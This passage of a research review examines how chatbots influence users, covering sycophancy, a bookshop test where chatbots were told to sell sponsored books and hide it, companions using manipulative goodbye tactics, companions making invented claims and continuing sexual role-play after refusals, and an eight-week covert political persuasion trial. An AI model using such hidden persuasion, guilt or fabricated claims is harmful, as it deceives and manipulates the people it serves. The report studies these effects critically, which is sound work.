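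This is probably because the chatbot still gave people useful information. It made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and their choices converged more when it raised a larger share of opposing arguments. People may also have learned to discount its praise. When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people's choices converged less but were no further apart than without a chatbot.

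The two experiments are compatible, because sycophancy can make advice worse while still leaving it better than no advice. The type of decision may also matter. Someone dividing money between investments has less pride at stake than someone who has just fallen out with a sister, and a chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel has few independent facts to offer.

Opinions on public policy may be harder to affect. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions on topics such as a four-day working week. But the version that put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident in their views. With around 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

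### Steering people's purchases

Advertising gives a company a reason to train or instruct its chatbot to sell. The company could go beyond personalised advertisements like those in ChatGPT and let a sponsor influence the chatbot's own recommendations. It could also draw on data from its other services. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app already uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its replies.

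In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in an online bookshop built for the experiment. Each of 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The system had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

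| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

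The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the labels reduced it by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Once they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about 5 points.

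The researchers told the chatbots to sell sponsored books but left the tactics to them. The chatbots tailored descriptions of sponsored books to the reader far more often than descriptions of other books, by 65 points when they had no instruction to hide their aim. The larger this gap was in a conversation, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored book. Two ways of putting people off the other books, adding warnings and describing them flatly, were even more strongly linked to that choice. The experiment did not include a persuasive chatbot that could not tailor its descriptions, so it does not show how much tailoring contributed.

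Salvi and colleagues have shown that commercial models can steer customers when an operator wants them to, but did not test whether any real assistant does this. Participants got the books for free and might be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, the shop picked its sponsored books at random, while a real seller could promote the ones that suited each reader.

### AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms

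Tailored advertisements look better in surveys than in real use. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and human-written advertisements. When both were tailored to readers' personalities, 400 participants liked them about equally, with 51.1% choosing the AI version. In a second study, 800 people saw advertisements that used general appeals, such as the approval of experts or other customers, and 59.1% preferred the AI version. AI therefore had a clear advantage only when it did not tailor the advertisements to individuals. But neither study compared tailored advertisements with untailored ones, and participants did not have to buy anything.

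*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested advertisements generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in real campaigns on Meta's platforms. The models tailored the advertisements to four demographic groups by adjusting the tone, adding themes relevant to the group or emphasising different parts of the source material. The tailored advertisements did not significantly increase engagement compared with untailored ones, and some kinds of tailoring reduced it in certain groups. Survey ratings of the same campaign material did not always match how people behaved in the campaigns.

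This result agrees with most experiments on political opinions, although demographic tailoring is much cruder than what a chatbot with months of conversations could attempt. Tailored wording also shifted Meta's delivery of the advertisements toward the intended group by up to 8%, even when the researchers had not asked Meta to target anyone. Tailored and untailored advertisements may therefore have reached somewhat different people, so it is harder to tell how much the wording itself affected engagement.

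## Companion chatbots: characters, shared history and role-play

A companion chatbot can influence its user through the story they share. The character seems to need the user, remembers details of their life and is part of a story that never has to end. The strongest evidence is about how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. In one experiment, clinging or teasing replies kept people in the chat 26 to 82 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. Interviews and forum posts describe much larger effects over months, including guilt, lost sleep and subscriptions that people felt unable to cancel. They also describe comfort and practice for real relationships. None of these studies tested whether a companion's character or past changes what users believe or buy.

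### The parts of a companion

A companion's language model receives each message together with a description of the character, details the user has mentioned before and the latest part of the conversation. In role-play, where the user and the chatbot each write for a character, that conversation is also the plot so far. The table gives invented examples for Ivo, a companion the nurse talks to after her shifts.

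| What the model receives | Example | Possible influence on the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Character description | Ivo is 41 and repairs clocks. His wife left without a word, and he dreads silence. | She feels she owes him an answer. |
| Remembered details | She works nights and misses her brother, who has moved abroad. | Ivo asks after her brother. A new companion would know nothing about him. |
| Plot so far | They have rented a cottage by the sea and are painting the kitchen. | If she stops now, the kitchen stays half painted. |

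The model continues this text in a way that fits all of it. It can sound hurt when the nurse logs off without any instruction from a developer, because a man who dreads silence would be hurt.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman had chosen a user-made character from a book she did not know, in which he has a mental illness. The chatbot seemed gentlemanly at first, but later it insulted her, told her to change her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. The threat may have come from the character description rather than from anything the company intended, but the company's safeguards did not block it.

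Apps add features that make a character seem more alive. Chen and Hiniker report that Replika can project a companion into the user's room through augmented reality. On another app, Nika AI, once a conversation passes 50 exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry that includes its supposed feelings about the conversation.

A general assistant can become a companion too. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Theodore Trovato, a customised version of Claude whose character is a woodworker with dark hair and a strong jaw. His partner Vera, 44, first used AI for small tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food, and says she never set out to create a companion. Six of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had relationships with general assistants. One of these relationships began when the chatbot ended an essay by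 thanking "my human partner". The user asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) argues that relationships with companion chatbots feel mutual because they combine replies that fit the moment, a remembered past and a recognisable personality. A character in a novel has a personality but cannot answer the reader, while the 1960s chatbot ELIZA could answer but kept no long-term history with its users. The researchers drew this explanation from forum posts and have not tested it experimentally.

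### What companions reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a study of what companion apps do when users try to leave. In a preliminary analysis of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, which gives an app a last chance to keep them.

The researchers then audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, they exchanged four messages with a character, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. The goodbyes were test messages in new conversations, so the characters had no shared history to draw on.

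Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. Participants then got a pop-up instruction to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table combines the results of the audit and the experiment.

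| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out: has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond: complains of getting no answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit: asks if the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
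| Emotional neglect: says it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six tactics kept people chatting longer, but the experiment tested only five.

The study's best-known result, that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, is based on the number of messages sent. People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say sent between 15 and 16 times as many messages as the control group, or 14 times more. The multiple is large because most people in the control group sent none. In absolute terms, people who got the reply sent about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

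#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words after every manipulative reply, but they did not spend more time, which is consistent with quick retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the results.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Much of the extra "engagement" therefore came from people trying to finish saying goodbye. The reply in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm drew the most hostility, with 33% reacting negatively, compared with 4% of those told that Jessie had one more thing to say.

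In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it evidently doesn't require a bond with the user. But 15 minutes is still a very short relationship, so this result is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for a year.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a chatbot on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, they averaged 74 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it pleaded that it existed only for them, compared with 46 after a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing scored 43, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company could therefore use the most effective tactic with little damage to its reputation. Noticing the manipulation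 is one defence, since De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intention to manipulate.

Participants in the experiments said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so probably few of them had their own reason to leave, such as catching a bus or going to sleep. Real users may be harder to delay, or easier if they have grown fond of the character.

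#### Where the tactics come from

The audit cannot show why the apps produced these replies. A company might have written them into its instructions, or the model might have learned them through training for longer conversations. They could also come from the fiction in the model's training data, in which lovers usually protest when one of them tries to leave.

Two findings suggest that the companies did not carefully tune these tactics. The most common tactic, asking whether the user is leaving already, was among the least effective in the experiment. Chai, whose developer had trained its bots for longer conversations, used the tactics at the lowest rate of the five apps that used them. However, the tactics might rank differently among users who are attached to their chatbots, and the audit covered only the first few minutes with each character.

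### Guilt in longer relationships

Guilt had no detectable role in the farewell experiment, where participants had only just met the chatbot. People in longer relationships describe it often.

Chen and Hiniker's interviewees came from seven countries and were aged 18 to 25 during at least part of the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. After one woman said good morning to her companion and told it she loved it, it kept asking whether she really did or was only using it. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman's companion asked jealous questions when she told it about her boyfriend, so she began to call him her "boy best friend".

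Knowing that the character is artificial does not reliably prevent such feelings. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. One user knew that the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because the chatbot seemed hurt. Another described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away.

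Some people prefer a companion without feelings. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. In three of them, people said they relied on chatbots because an AI cannot be hurt, so they could say anything without harming or disappointing anyone. They would lose this advantage with a companion that claims to suffer.

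#### What these reports can show

The reports show that such experiences occur and what they are like, but not how common they are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts containing words about attachment, distress and overuse, and Shen and colleagues looked for discussions of addiction. Someone who enjoys ten minutes with a companion before bed has little reason to write such a post. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had already written publicly about their relationships.

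The reports also leave cause and effect unclear, since a teenager may lose friends because of a companion or turn to one after losing friends. Ages are uncertain too, because a language model estimated which posts teenagers had written. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its "teenage" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled that way.

The chat excerpts are better evidence of what companions write because they preserve the exact words. But participants chose which excerpts to share, so dramatic exchanges such as quarrels may be over-represented because they are easier to remember than ordinary conversations.

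### Shared history and the cost of leaving

A remembered detail can make a companion chatbot seem to care. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would suddenly bring up something small she had mentioned days earlier, which made her feel that it had truly remembered. For another, the companion "became more than a tool" as the app collected more information about her. An ordinary search of stored memories can produce this effect whether or not the company intends to create attachment.

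Shared history also makes a companion chatbot harder to leave. Some teenagers in the posts copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. One expected that a copy on another service would not feel like the same companion, even with the same description. Another kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. A shop's loyalty points have a similar effect, but their value is easier to work out than that of a shared history.

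Companies sometimes remind users of what they would lose by leaving. When a user starts to delete a Character.AI account, the company itself, rather than a character, uses the language of a relationship, warning that deletion will erase chats, memories and "the love that we shared". One person quoted by Shen and colleagues found the wording manipulative and worried about its effect on children.

The company can also end or alter the relationship by changing the model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after a personality update. Namvarpour and colleagues quote someone who considered an updated character dead, although the account and the old chats still existed. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the standard menu in ChatGPT. It restored access for paying users after protests, including from people attached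 to the older model's personality.

These reactions show that a company can make it harder for users to leave a chatbot even if the character never asks them to stay. They do not prove that the model had influenced people's opinions or decisions on anything else.

### Claims and requests inside the fiction

Role-play can make a request part of the plot. One woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during quarrels, and she had to win him back. The app limited free daily messages, and she told Chen and Hiniker that arguments used them up quickly, after which she had to pay. She could have judged the price if the app had simply asked for more money, but in the story paying was a way to make peace. Her account doesn't establish that the company designed the quarrels to sell messages.

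A companion chatbot can use its fictional past to support a claim about the real world. Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of her surroundings, and it recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she later found the restaurant and asked how it knew, it said that it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew the trip was invented and still felt less lonely. The companion had given false evidence for a useful recommendation of a real restaurant. A company could promote a restaurant in the same way, though nothing suggests that anyone had paid for this recommendation.

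Companion chatbots can also combine advice with affection. When a woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her chatbot told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood. This may have been kind, but it also presented the chatbot as more understanding than her family, although it had heard only her side.

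Some companions claim that the fiction is true. One wrote that it existed whether or not the user believed it did. Another assured a woman that it would recognise her at once if it entered the real world, and she concluded that it probably did love her. The story appears to have changed what she believed, at least about the chatbot. But she had asked whether it would find her, so she may already have hoped for that answer.

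Fiction might weaken people's objections because objecting interrupts the scene. Earlier research on stories suggests that readers may object less when objecting would spoil their enjoyment. In role-play, the user must also decide whether to answer as her character or as herself. If Ivo asks her to skip a friend's birthday to finish the kitchen, she can refuse within the story, but she has to step outside it to question why the app produced that request.

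Stepping outside the role-play does not always work. Teenagers described characters they had set up as parents that turned sexual, and characters that continued after a clear refusal. One chatbot kept using sexual language and making unwanted contact after the user said they were underage. The users sometimes edited the chatbot's messages to restore the role they had asked for.

### Escapist role-play

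Shen and colleagues sorted compulsive use into three types and could assign 224 of their 334 entries to one of them. The largest type, with 125 entries, was escapist role-play, in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds and neglect their lives outside them. Another 86 entries involved attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 involved asking an assistant endless questions.

The researchers explain this by comparing chatbots to a genie that gives people exactly the story they want for almost no effort. A chatbot can always continue the plot or start another version of it, whereas a novel ends and a human writing partner gets tired. One person kept thinking about how to continue countless stories. Another spent whole days writing prompts and reading about characters, and neglected their schoolwork.

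Role-players and people attached to companions described somewhat different problems. Among entries that mentioned symptoms, 66% of those about role-play and 47% of those about companionship said the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts. Trouble managing emotions was more common with companionship (36%, against 17% for role-play). These figures depend on what people chose to write, and the types overlap, since a character in an adventure can also be a lover.

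In 22 role-play entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. Some had struggled with it before they used a chatbot, so the chatbot may have strengthened an existing habit. One person was already fantasising about a public figure when they found a bot modelled on him.

Different things also helped role-players and companion users stop. Hobbies and other creative outlets, such as writing stories without AI, helped in 18 of the 19 role-play entries that mentioned them. Among entries that mentioned spending time with real people, it helped in all four about companionship and none of the three about role-play. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but they make sense if role-players miss the story and companion users miss the relationship.

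Researchers still disagree about whether to call this addiction. Critics say there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives. The entries include examples of such impairment but no clinical diagnoses. Shen and colleagues selected these entries because the writers described their own use as addictive.

### Comfort, practice and control

Companions can also help people. Chen and Hiniker cite *AI companions reduce loneliness*, an article by De Freitas and others in the Journal of Consumer Research, as evidence of this benefit. They also cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from other people. Both findings can be true, because a companion can ease loneliness in the short term without leading to more friendships later.

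SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a study led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. Users who confided most freely in companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The blog presents this as evidence that confiding in a chatbot reduces well-being. But the association doesn't establish that, because unhappy people may have more to confide and those without friends have fewer alternatives.

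The teenagers' posts contain many examples of chatbots helping them. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush about their feelings. Some found it easier to write a scene about panic than to describe their own panic directly. One person in the study by Shen and colleagues credited a chatbot with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care.

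A story can help in these cases because it is less risky than real life. A rejected apology in a chat does less harm than one in a friendship, and the user can stop, change the setting or try the conversation again. People who value this control also object to rules that treat every companion as a sexual risk. Some teenagers wanted platforms to block sexual material for minors without removing the characters that comforted them.

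However, users who control the plot may not control how it affects them. One person in Shen and colleagues' sample, posting about compulsive use, described having built a fantasy world with no problems and complete control over events. Some teenagers found that the personality they played in the app was changing how they behaved elsewhere, which a shy user playing a brave character might welcome. Others worried that they were becoming more like their characters than they wanted.

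### Does the character's story change minds?

The farewell experiments come closest to an answer, but they varied only the reply to the goodbye and, in one experiment, how long people had chatted beforehand, not the character's personality or past. The As-If Machine experiments found that writing a story about one's own life could shift people's opinions on an unfamiliar issue, but those stories took a few minutes and involved no continuing companion. The interviews and posts cover long relationships but have no comparison group.

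A direct test could give volunteers the same companion, Ivo, for a month and vary only his past. In one group, Ivo would have sold his car years ago and would occasionally mention the bus. In the other, he would restore old motorbikes. Neither version would argue about transport. Afterwards, the volunteers would say whether they would be better off without a car and choose between a car-sharing voucher and a fuel voucher. A third group could receive the same remarks about buses from an assistant without a character, to separate the effect of Ivo's story from that of the information in it.

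Such an experiment would be easier to run with new users than with people who already love a companion, because researchers would have to change the past of a character those people feel they know. Some would probably react as they do to a model update, and their distress could affect their answers more than anything Ivo said about the bus.

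## What repeated use of a personalised assistant does over days and weeks

In trials lasting from five days to two months, people grew more attached to a chatbot as they used it, but personalisation added little to that attachment. The longest trial tested covert political persuasion, and eight weeks of it changed opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. These trials mostly recruited ordinary adults, few of whom had sought a companion.

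Most experiments on AI persuasion, including the tests of tailoring, measure the effect of one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot on a topic the researchers chose. They may understate the influence of a familiar assistant, which its user may have come to trust and which can return to a subject many times. They may also overstate it, because a user may never raise the subject. For example, the nurse's chatbot cannot easily promote car-sharing if she only asks it about recipes.

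Familiarity alone doesn't guarantee trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 experiment, an assistant helped people with several questions and then argued for a wrong answer. Its earlier help made it more persuasive only if people had received feedback on the earlier questions. Users rarely get such feedback on political arguments or marriage advice.

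### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of personalisation over time. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

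- **Memory.** The chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which a model updated after each day.
- **Survey profile.** The chatbot received a description of the person's personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events, drawn from a questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.
- **Neither.** The chatbot started afresh every day.

Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more personalised than the version without personalisation, but felt no closer to them. Each day, they chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day in every group, and averaged 4.22 with a survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. Participants also found the chatbot more competent and more useful each day, whether or not it was personalised.

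The trial had no group that answered the same questions without using a chatbot, so part of the rise could come from the changing topics or repeating the questions. The comparison between versions is more reliable, but the researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Personalisation didn't make people more gullible either. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did.

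#### Why memory cannot explain the first day

Participants also rated whether they would act on the day's advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the group with neither. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have become acquainted.

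That could apply to the survey group, but not to the memory group, because on the first day the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to summarise and so had no information about its user. Its instructions were different, however, because the researchers had told both personalised chatbots that the user's personal context was available and that very few replies should be generic. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that giving the memory chatbot these instructions before it had any context to use may explain the gap.

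The first day therefore accidentally tested the instructions without the data. The gap was almost as large in the memory group as in the survey group, so the instructions may explain most of it in both. They also make the later results harder to interpret, because the memory group differed from the group with neither in both instructions and data. A fourth group, with the instructions but a permanently empty memory, would have separated their effects.

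People in every group became more willing to act on the advice. The increase was steepest in the survey group, which had closed about half of its initial gap by the fifth day.

#### Disclosure and advice from other people

A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants revealed about themselves. The count rose in every group, but about 60% faster in the memory group than in the group with neither (0.25 a day compared with 0.16). The memory group did not, however, rate its conversations as deeper or more intimate than the other groups did. People may not notice how much they tell a chatbot that remembers them. Or the chatbot may bring up something like yesterday's quarrel and prompt an update, which adds to the count without feeling more intimate. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed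 statistical significance.

After the five days, people in the memory group and the group with neither were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. On a seven-point scale, it ended 0.30 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for friends than in the group with neither, though the difference for friends could be due to chance.

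Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so is a poorer substitute for a friend. But the survey group felt just as close to its chatbot as the other groups did to theirs, which counts against this explanation. The drop in the other two groups is also hard to interpret, since spending five days thinking about strained relationships might make anyone warier of other people.

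A longer experiment suggests that flattery can have a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people use a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

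### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. If *a* stands for the model's activity at one layer and *v* for the vector, the altered activity is

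*a*′ = *a* + *λv*

The number *λ* controls how warm and humanlike the chatbot acts. At *λ* = 1, it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while at *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal. Users find this setting harder to override through conversation than written instructions.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table shows average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

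| Outcome | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding | Memory against no memory |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | No clear effect |
| The chatbot is helpful | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory had little effect, even though participants easily noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 with memory and 33 without. They also rated the relationship-seeking versions about 13 points more personalised than the others, even without memory, so a friendly manner can give some of the impression of personalisation that memory is meant to give.

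Relationship-seeking chatbots also increased attachment. People were sadder when each week's conversations ended (6.0 points), felt better understood (10.3 points) and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (5.8 points). A moderate dose of relationship-seeking (*λ* = 0.5) had the strongest effects. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.28.

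Over the month, enjoyment and attachment diverged. The relationship-seeking chatbots' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4, while participants' sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because some people's ratings will rise or fall in this pattern by chance. The comparison between chatbots is more informative, because chance should affect both groups equally.

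Neither memory nor relationship-seeking had a detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The steering vector affected sycophancy as well as friendliness. In separate tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose slightly below the trial's range to 89% at a dose slightly above it. Some of the attachment may therefore come from flattery.

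#### A belief that changed with repeated use

The relationship-seeking chatbots made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session, the effect was 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people believe about AI in general.

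This is the clearest sign in these trials that influence can build up, but the timing of the questions weakens the evidence. The daily users answered right after their last conversation, whereas the single-session group answered about a month after its only one. A single conversation might have had an equally large effect that had faded by then. Asking the daily users again after a month without the chatbot could have ruled this out.

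### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could covertly influence its users' politics. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice and a phone app. After registered voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

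For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these other groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

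| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying adults $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

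The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support for the payment could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing.

#### Persuasive power and delivered exposure

An experiment that assigns participants a single conversation measures an argument's persuasive power, which is how far it moves people who receive it. The experiment guarantees that participants receive the argument, so it doesn't measure delivered exposure, which is how much of the argument reaches people in ordinary use.

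In this trial, 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income, and the figure would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

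The average effect on a whole group equals the share of people the argument reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. The instructions led the chatbot to argue its assigned side at least once with an additional 51% of users, which gives

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.034

The share is lower than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't argue the assigned side. If the covert effect were smaller only because the argument didn't reach everyone, it would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). But even those who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

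Much of the remaining gap probably exists because a passing remark is a much weaker message than a whole conversation, but timing may also contribute. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, but this group was small and not random, so the figure is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so they could not measure how quickly the effect of the open conversation faded.

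More persuasive remarks didn't seem to have more effect. People whose earlier chats suggested many ways to bring up the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose chats suggested few, but their opinions moved no further.

A side experiment shows that a chatbot on the same platform can persuade when the topic is certain to come up. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

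A company could increase exposure by raising its topic more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group found the platform more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they did not use it measurably less during the trial, so the commercial cost is uncertain.

#### Imported preferences

Participants who already used another chatbot could transfer their personalisation to the platform by asking that chatbot for a "handoff document" containing their instructions, preferences and conversation history. The platform added this document to the text its own model received before each reply. This made the trial more realistic, because these participants did not have to start again with a chatbot that had no information about them.

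But the document was available in all three groups, so the 0.034 measures the effect of the covert instructions on a platform that was already personalised for many of its users. It doesn't show whether personalisation made the covert arguments stronger or weaker. To find out, the researchers would have had to withhold the document from a random half of each group and compare the covert effect with and without it.

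The chatbot also chose which side to argue based on each user's opinion, but this doesn't test tailoring either, because the instructions did not ask it to choose arguments that suited the person.

### What the trials leave out

Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant. Researchers cannot easily assign someone to a chatbot for years, but they can ask existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a 2026 trial, paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks or one day. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable, although they had mostly used AI for practical tasks. The trial did not test persuasion. It also admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to accept.

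Averages from the general population can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people. Suppose a relationship-seeking chatbot lowered emotional health by a full standard deviation in 2% of users and didn't affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the 0.05 margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

People who seek out a companion may also respond differently from people assigned one by researchers. In the same trial, only 5% of participants had used an AI designed for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But people who wanted social connection saw the companion as more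 human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

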